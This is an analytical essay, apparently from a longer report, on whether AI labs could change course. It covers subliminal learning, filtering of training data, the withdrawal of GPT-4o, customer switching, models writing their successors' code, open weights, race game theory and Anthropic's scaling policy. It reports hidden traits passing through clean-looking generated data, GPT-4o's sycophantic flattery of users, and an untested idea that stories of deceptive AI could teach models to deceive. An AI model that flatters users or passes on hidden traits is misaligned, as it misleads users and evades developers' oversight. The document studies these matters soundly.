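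Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential. They repeated the experiment many times with small language models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unaltered model. The table gives the share of runs in which a student favoured the animal more than every control did, and the typical size of the increase in those runs.

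| How teacher and student were related | Runs above every control | Median increase in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
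| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Evidence of transfer between unrelated models is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student for any of the three animals tested.

Part of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues generated new sequences with the same number frequencies but in random order, and in the Pythia models these still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. A filter that looks for words about animals would not detect these frequencies.

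These were small models with harmless preferences, so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain. The risk is probably greatest for a lab that trains new models on the outputs of closely related ones, which is also the most convenient approach. Such a lab might pass on an unwanted trait through data that look clean, even if its leaders sincerely want to remove it.

Ordinary prose can change a model's preferences too. Tang and colleagues trained some teacher models on invented documents that described an animal as the one people love most, and the models adopted the preference. Similarly, training a model on thousands of stories about AI systems deceiving their users could make it more likely to deceive, while accounts of honest systems could have the opposite effect. The animal experiments make this plausible, but a preference for an animal is much simpler than a habit of honesty,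 and post-training might reverse either effect. If the effect is real, leaders who wanted a different model could change the mixture of training documents without controlling what everyone else writes about AI.

### What a lab can filter, buy or make

If a lab's leaders changed their minds about what their model should learn while the web and their rivals stayed the same, the easiest change would be to filter the training data, because the lab already chooses what goes into it. But filters make mistakes, and the web is so large that even rare mistakes add up. Suppose a lab has 10 billion pages, of which 10 million explain how to break into computers. A filter that catches 95% of these leaves 500,000. If it also discards 1% of the other pages, the lab loses about 100 million useful ones.

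Filters used on real training data can miss nonsense text. Some website owners use programs that trap AI crawlers in a maze of nonsense pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found one of these pages in FineWeb, a public training collection, even though it included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch". FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence. The researchers estimate that 3% of the archived maze pages get through FineWeb's cleaning.

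Buying data gives a lab better control over quality, but the seller can refuse, raise the price or also sell to rivals. Making data by rephrasing still requires human text, but a lab can save money by using a smaller model. Kang and colleagues found that a model with about 8 billion parameters rephrased web text as usefully as larger ones.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a good test of what a lab can do by itself. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments, while trying to keep its general coding skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that extended the "absolute frontier of cyber capability".

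On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Its failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But it still did better than its predecessor, so the measures undid only part of the unrestricted version's improvement.

The most likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot had chosen to keep. A model that can find a bug to fix it can already do much of an attacker's work. Removing more of the hacking ability might also have removed some of the coding ability that attracts Moonshot's customers. Moonshot acknowledges that the model can still identify security flaws, according to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026).

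Sales figures would be needed to show whether Moonshot lost customers because of the removal, but the company still released what it calls its most capable open-weight model of this size. This is evidence against the middle claim, at least for a change this limited, because one lab departed from usual practice on its own and kept improving its models.

Moonshot may have acted on principle, in anticipation of new export rules, or both. A week before the release, China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find security flaws. The decision applied only to the model as Moonshot trained it. Because the company published the weights on 4 November, anyone with enough chips and suitable data can try to train the missing skills back in.

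## Deployment: customers, release schedules and reliance on AI inside labs

Once a lab sells a model, customers come to depend on it, the lab comes to depend on their payments, and its engineers may use the model to build the next one. Any of these dependencies could keep the lab on the same course after its leaders change their minds.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and for more than a year it was the model most people used in ChatGPT. Many liked its warm, chatty manner, but it could also be sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. An update in April 2025 made this so much worse that OpenAI reversed it within days.

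On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Users protested under the slogan "keep 4o". Some had built their work around the model, and others said they had lost a friend. About a day later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers and admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued it. Within a week it was back on the menu for all paying customers. Altman said he would give plenty of notice before removing it in future.

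The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and on 13 February it did so permanently, despite another protest. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure makes the group look smaller than it was, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o by then. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so hundreds of thousands of people may have lost a model they preferred.

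This case shows only that users can delay a lab's withdrawal of a model, not that they can stop it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o six months later than it had intended, and in the meantime it mainly had to keep an old model running. Because that was little burden, the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if keeping the model had been expensive or plainly dangerous. OpenAI also faced some pressure to withdraw the model. In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to delusions and suicides.

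The protest may have had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI said the complaints had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users more control over ChatGPT's tone. Leaders who wanted a less warm assistant that didn't flatter users would have to disappoint the same people with each new version.

Companies can be just as attached to a model, for practical reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires one, and an opinion piece in Observer argues that many regulated businesses need longer than that to test a replacement and get it approved. Such customers make it awkward to withdraw an old model, but they don't require the lab to build a new one. If all customers wanted to keep an existing model, as GPT-4o's admirers did, a lab could stop training new models and keep selling the ones it had.

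### Revenue from new models

Most paying customers switch to new models much faster. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's account of the prospectus. The pattern is similar among customers of all the labs. The web-hosting company Vercel runs AI Gateway, which passes requests from developers' software to hundreds of models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that 81% of the tokens AI Gateway handled in July 2026 ran on models that had not been on the service six months earlier.

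The 80% includes revenue from customers who moved from one version of Claude to the next and might have gone on paying for the old one, so a lab that released nothing for six months would not necessarily lose four-fifths of its revenue. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) describes many moves of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the Sonnet family's traffic in its first full month, although the earlier versions were still available. Customers clearly prefer newer models when they can get them, but we can't tell from Anthropic's revenue figure how many would leave if there were no newer Claude.

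Customers who buy new models do not always choose the most powerful one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it was the company's most capable model and by far its most expensive. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that, over the following month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that customers of Ramp, a business payments company, bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. On Vercel's service, Fable 5's share of all spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, while the share of Opus 5, at about half the price, rose to 22.5%.

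This leaves more room for restraint than the 80% suggests. A lab whose leaders were worried about their strongest model could withhold it and still sell new mid-priced models, where much of the demand seems to be. That demand would help less if they wanted to stop training strong models altogether, since labs often make their cheaper models by distilling the expensive ones.

### How easily customers leave

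How much business a lab loses by skipping a release depends on whether its customers switch to another lab. Vercel says developers who use its AI Gateway can switch to another lab's model with "a one-line change". Teams that make more than 10 million requests a month regularly use an average of 35 models. They might use a cheap model to sort requests and a frontier model for the difficult step. If one lab raises its prices or has an outage, these teams can send their work elsewhere within hours.

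Many of them have moved work to open-weight models, as TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports. The table combines the article's figures with earlier ones from Vercel.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 13% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | About 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

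The share of tokens overstates how much business the closed labs lost. In August, tokens from closed models cost about eight times as much on average as tokens from open models, so a company could move its bulk work to DeepSeek and keep paying Anthropic for the rest. Anthropic still received 64% of all spending on the service that month. The later rise in open models' share of spending is probably more worrying for closed labs. Vercel attributes July's increase almost entirely to new models from Moonshot and another Chinese lab, Z.ai, which customers chose for demanding work that used to go to closed models.

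By autumn, turnover was faster still. A typical model reached its peak within four weeks of launch and had a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* adds that three in four teams using a model had moved to another within a month of its peak, and that six in ten of those went to a different lab, which implies that about 45% of the teams using a model moved to a rival lab within a month of its peak. Anthropic's share of spending on the service had halved since December, to about 32%.

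However, Anthropic's total sales rose steeply in October, so it is very unlikely that the company was losing half its customers at the time. Clubic points out that people choose a gateway because it makes switching easy, so they are bound to switch more than other customers do. Part of the fall may also come from growing use of other kinds of model on the service, such as video generators.

Elsewhere the evidence of customer loyalty is fairly strong. Ramp Economics Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that among businesses using platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models, 93.2% also used Anthropic and 85.8% used OpenAI. These businesses were mostly adding suppliers rather than replacing them. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, which means that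 customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spend about $900, even after accounting for those who cut back or left. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that companies have built the programming tool Claude Code so deeply into their testing and compliance systems that a better rival model won't displace it.

But the retention figure comes from a year in which nearly everyone bought more AI, so it is weak evidence of loyalty. Anthropic also depends heavily on a few buyers. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Meta and Microsoft have spent billions on Anthropic's technology and are now pushing their staff to use in-house alternatives, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits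 from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, rose tenfold in the months after early August.

Labs would have more room to slow down if their customers were loyal, but customers who compare models can easily switch. Larch, the invented lab, earns $1.5 billion a month and spends $1.3 billion. Suppose it has $2 billion in savings and releases nothing for six months. If it loses 5% of its remaining revenue each month, it makes a profit at first, then a small loss, and finishes with about $1.75 billion. If it loses 20% a month, it runs out of money in the fifth month. The leaders' intentions, the contracts and the savings are the same in both cases.

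Nobody outside the labs knows which rate is closer to the truth, but two episodes from 2026 give some idea. Export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for three weeks in June. When it came back on 1 July, daily use on Vercel's service returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it. Most of the earlier users had apparently switched to something else. This is weak evidence about loyalty, because the model was so new in June that few teams could have come to rely on it, but it suggests that a lab can find buyers for a good model after a short absence.

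The other episode was Anthropic's third quarter, when its revenue grew by 45%, down from 145% in the second. thezvi blames the slowdown largely on model quality, as many users disliked the latest versions of Opus and OpenAI's new model impressed people, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. If he is right, customers respond quickly when a lab falls behind, but Anthropic's revenue still grew fast. Anthropic was releasing models throughout, so a lab that released none would presumably have done worse. For a frontier lab in a growing market, customers' behaviour supports the weak claim, but the middle claim would need evidence of a much steeper loss.

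Price cuts could change this. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September. According to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's article, the price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024. A lab that still sells an old model has to keep lowering its price to hold on to customers, but the cost of its compute contracts doesn't fall to match. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan thinks that even a 90% cut would not shrink total spending on AI as long as usage keeps growing at its current pace. That growth would help a lab with an ageing model less than the industry as a whole, because much of the new usage would go to its rivals.

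### Models that write their successors' code

Labs are also among the heaviest users of their own models. PitchBook reports that more than 80% of the production code merged at Anthropic goes through Claude, and that each engineer now produces about eight times as much code a day as before. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that two years later AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code.

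Writing eight times as much code can speed up research by much less than a factor of eight. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and engineers spend 40 of them writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, those 40 days shrink to 5 and the project takes 65 days, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast overall. If coding took just 20 of the 100 days, the project would be about 1.2 times as fast. The rest of the time goes on deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips and working out what the results mean. More code may also contain more mistakes for someone to find.

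The best outside estimate of the overall effect at Anthropic comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Anthropic invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff. In autumn 2026 the researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that help from AI was much of the reason, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. But Anthropic's research compute also grew enormously over that year, so it is hard to separate the two causes. It is also easiest to train models and measure their progress on well-specified tasks, so the estimate may not hold for vaguer work. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic lost as much progress by postponing its next pretraining run six weeks as it would have lost in twelve weeks a year earlier.

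Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement (using AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same) was a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

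The two statements may not be about the same thing. Kavukcuoglu could have had later models in mind, or he may use the term for any help AI gives researchers. A lab's chief also has reasons to sound as though he is keeping up with competitors. The October report rests on a measurement, so it is better evidence for the period it covers. But a steady trend doesn't prove that AI made no difference. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, researchers may need more and more help from AI to keep the same pace, and Google's progress would have slowed without it.

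Anthropic has gone further and made this kind of research part of its business plan. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the plan centers on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes a passage from the prospectus in which Anthropic warns that using AI to speed up research may improve models' capabilities faster than the company can develop safety measures to match.

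Labs that rely on their own models are mostly still pursuing the goals they already had. An engineer who wants a program and gets Claude to write it has the same goal and a quicker way to reach it. Anthropic's stated reason for closing the loop is fear of its competitors, which is closer to Dafoe's account of selection than to reverse adaptation, Winner's term for adjusting ends to suit the means already in place. Reverse adaptation would mean that a lab had begun to choose its goals because its models were good at pursuing them. For example, it might put most of its effort into well-specified problems, where AI speeds up the work, and neglect safety questions that nobody knows how to specify. That could easily happen without anyone deciding on it, and none of the published figures on code or pace would reveal it.

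Winner's technological imperative fits better. It is the rule that whoever adopts a technology must also supply what it needs. Engineers who merge eight times as much code can't read all of it as carefully as they used to. They need automatic tests and probably other AI models to review it, plus compute to run those models. A lab that went back to writing code by hand would need many more engineers or have to accept much slower work on everything, including safety research.

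Leaders who wanted to slow down could keep the model their engineers already use and decline to train a stronger one. Reliance on AI makes it hard to return to older ways of working, but it puts much less pressure on a lab that keeps its current tools. The lab would still fall behind rivals whose tools kept improving, though that pressure would come from competition rather than from its reliance on AI.

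Internal use also makes a slowdown harder to recognise from outside. A lab can withhold a new model from customers while its researchers use it every day to build the next one. The lab would give up sales and the public would see a pause, but research might be going faster than ever.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because the model ran only on machines that OpenAI or its partners controlled. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could not have stopped people who liked the model from running it, however sycophantic the model turned out to be.

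Model weights are files, so anyone who has downloaded them can copy them, share them and run them on rented chips without contacting the developer. Those copies still work if the developer deletes the original. The developer can change the licence or publish a safer version, but it can't make people switch or find those who keep the old version privately. Because a lab can't undo publication, one that is unsure whether to publish can keep both options open only by waiting.

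This also affects labs that publish no weights. Suppose a closed lab finishes a model and holds it back for six months for safety reasons. If open models trail by about four months, as Epoch AI estimates, then for the last two months anyone can download a roughly equivalent model. The lab's customers can switch to that model, and the abilities the lab was worried about are available anyway. The gap might widen if rivals had no new model to distill, but four months is a rough guide to how long one closed lab can keep an ability from becoming publicly available by itself.

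Open weights also set a lasting limit on prices. Even if Moonshot raised its prices, went bankrupt or agreed to slow down, other companies could still run Kimi K3.1 Pro and sell access to it, within the terms of its licence. A closed lab has to offer something better or cheaper than every open model already released, so it always has a reason to release new ones.

Something close to the strong claim is true for abilities that open models already have. Labs and governments together might restrict the chips needed to run such a model at scale, but they couldn't collect all the copies. Customers may tire of an open model within a couple of months, as they do of other models, but someone who wants it for an attack can keep using it for years. The claim doesn't extend to unpublished models, because releasing each of those is still a developer's decision.

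## Competition: why labs that want restraint may not practise it

If every lab held back at once, Larch, the invented lab, would keep most of its customers. Many leaders of real labs say they would like to slow down. Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. Whether they can trust each other to slow down depends on what each would gain by rushing while the others held back.

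### Two games that look alike

Suppose Larch and one rival each decide whether to develop their next model carefully or rush it. Each gets 3 if both are careful, but only 1 if both rush, because then neither gains a lead and both face a greater risk of disaster. A careful lab gets 0 if its rival rushes. The table shows Larch's payoffs, with two possible values for rushing alone. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

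| | Larch is careful | Larch rushes (if rushing alone pays 4) | Larch rushes (if rushing alone pays 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival is careful | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rival rushes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a lab that rushes alone gets 4, Larch does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't rush, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both rush and get 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had rushed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

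If rushing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a rusher would suffer from any disaster it caused, Larch should do whatever it expects its rival to do. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, the expected value for Larch is 3*p* if it is careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it rushes. Larch therefore does better by being careful when *p* is above one half.

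In a stag hunt, labs need good reasons to trust each other, such as inspections or published test results. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a lab that is certain its rival will be careful still gains most by rushing. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 1 for rushing. Leaders who mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt will be careful and lose out, while those who make the opposite mistake will rush when a little reassurance would have been enough to keep both labs careful.

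*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for AI capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats the AI race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, after multiplying the rival's by a number that represents the intensity of the rivalry. If that number is 1 and both states have a capability of 10, each has a security of 0. If one state pauses while the other advances to 12, the paused state's security falls to −2.

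That formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both states. The paper leaves it out because defeat by an opponent is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one. Leaders may well think like this, but the result depends mostly on assuming that they do. If they gave enough weight to a shared disaster, rushing while the other state took care could become worth less to them than both states taking care, and the race would be a stag hunt.

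### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race predates frontier labs in today's sense. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) imagines *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, winning depends more on capability than on cutting corners.

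A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It loses *ε*/*n*, because the risk of disaster rises by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value is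 above 1, the teams choose *s* = 1.

If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader needs only enough of an advantage to deter the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *Δ*, so its expected payoff from competing is at most *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore gives up if *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*, and the leader sets *s* at exactly *Δ*/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%.

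The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race with *μ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both usually make a disaster more likely. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

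The odder result, that ignorance is safest, depends on the model's assumptions that teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do. The percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real labs. Even with these limits, the model shows how teams may together make a disaster likely although every one of them wants to avoid it.

### Races with more than one move

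Real labs watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh model this with two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible. Firms can avoid this danger by matching the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

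A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. If its rival's speed stays the same, a firm that races instead of pacing adds (1 − *g*)*α* to its profit growth. If both firms race instead of pacing, each adds only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant, *λ*, whenever capability is ahead of safety research. The outcome depends on how *λ* compares with those two gains.

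With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the gains are 1 and 0.5. If *λ* is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because either would do better by racing. If *λ* is above 1, they cannot sustain permanent racing, because a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept going. Between these cutoffs, the firms may settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 at *g* = 0.9, because a firm then has little to gain by running ahead.

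The incentive to race may be quite small. In one example from the middle range, the leader faces a rival that will never slow down. The leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slowed down, and 0.3448 if it raced at once. Unilateral restraint, meaning restraint without any assurance that rivals will do the same, would cost the leader about 1.5% of its value, enough for a firm that only maximises profit to reject it.

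Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide a new model until it is deployed, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams use information to judge how far they must cut precautions to win, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms use it to detect cheating and retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's model better fits labs that release several models a year. But it has only two firms, both of which know how dangerous the technology is and would lose everything in a disaster. If a disaster mostly hurt other people, profit alone would give the firms much less reason to slow down.

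*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Unsafe choices added to a player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

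The researchers predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In an unplanned analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. In the most detailed versions of that analysis, the odds of a participant making an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

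The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead made unsafe choices significantly less likely in one of those versions (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113). The players were also risking their own winnings, not anyone else's safety. Still, players were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent made a safe move. Such imitation is expected in a stag hunt, and it could favour restraint. AI models may be less flexible. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier models playing the same kind of race follow more extreme policies than people do.

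### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case of a lab changing its safety rules because of its rivals. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) divided models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they were and set precautions for each level. It promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for the precautions in place, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

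The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen these rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

The exception soon grew. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the change to the policy's second version, of October 2024. That version let Anthropic lower its precautions if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Even so, in the May edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

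Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as its own commitment, but turned many of the stricter measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

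An appendix lists how Anthropic will respond to competitors. The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
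| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

These promises would suit a stag hunt, since Anthropic commits to being careful if everyone else is. They do not cover the case where several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. If Anthropic then goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe the competition and explain its reasoning in a published risk report. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if that argument played a major part in the decision.

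Later versions changed less. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. This does not commit it to pausing, but it does mean that the appendix is not a complete list of reasons to stop. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

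The July edition also redefined "highly capable". A model can qualify if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic won't count cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled within a year is similar to this threshold but concerned well-specified tasks, whereas the policy covers progress in overall capability, compared with progress made without much help from AI.

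### Did competition force the change?

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 of the policy and had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that getting responsible companies to slow down alone was never part of his plan, and that he regrets the original policy gave that impression. His account differs from the view that good intentions gave way to competition.

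Karnofsky also thought the promise distorted judgement inside the company. If staff concluded that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have to stop work for years, so they were under great pressure to conclude that it had not. He did not think their decisions were unreasonable. But tests often left them unable to show either that a model was safe or that it was dangerous. He expected a lab that paused on such evidence to look as if it were raising a false alarm.

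Karnofsky denies that labs face a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, but they would still rather all be careful than all rush. If some companies would rather race than have everyone slow down, they are in what game theorists call deadlock. Trust or a voluntary bargain wouldn't help then, and only outside pressure could. Karnofsky doesn't name the companies, so it is hard to check whether their leaders have these preferences.

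The case is therefore mixed evidence on whether labs are constrained. Anthropic withdrew its promise before any rival had forced it to choose, and its stated reason was mainly that pausing alone would make the world less safe. It did not say that it couldn't afford to pause, and its finances later in 2026 suggest that it could have managed a short pause. Anthropic's fear of losing its place in safety research gives some support to the middle claim, that no lab can depart from the pipeline's course alone and survive at the frontier. But that fear is a forecast by an interested party, and it applies much better to a long pause than to a short one.

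Shareholders add another pressure. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its safety measures could slow it down relative to rivals. The warning also protects the company if it chooses caution, because investors will have bought their shares knowing about the risk.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's actions, but under tighter conditions than those in the second version of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI must first confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

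Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of February 2025, is looser. Google describes its precautions as recommendations for the industry and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Google could therefore decline to adopt them even if no rival had done anything dangerous.

All three labs judge for themselves whether the conditions apply. OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than its rival prevents standards from collapsing completely, but still ties them to the least careful developer. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10 and OpenAI's scored 9. If a rival released a dangerous model with a score of 3, and OpenAI judged that lowering its own safeguards would hardly change the overall risk, it could drop to 4 and still be safer than the rival. A third lab with the same rule could then cite the same rival to justify lowering its own safeguards.

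### If we stop, others will go on

Behind these clauses is an argument that people in many industries have used. Applied to AI, it has four steps:

1. Rivals are close enough to build the same thing soon.
2. They would carry on at much the same speed if we stopped.
3. So stopping would achieve nothing.
4. If stopping would achieve nothing, we do nothing wrong by going on.

Rivals seem close. Epoch AI estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones, and other closed labs may be closer. But even four months could be enough to test a model properly or repair a serious weakness. The gap also measures only how quickly rivals follow a leader, and they might progress more slowly without one.

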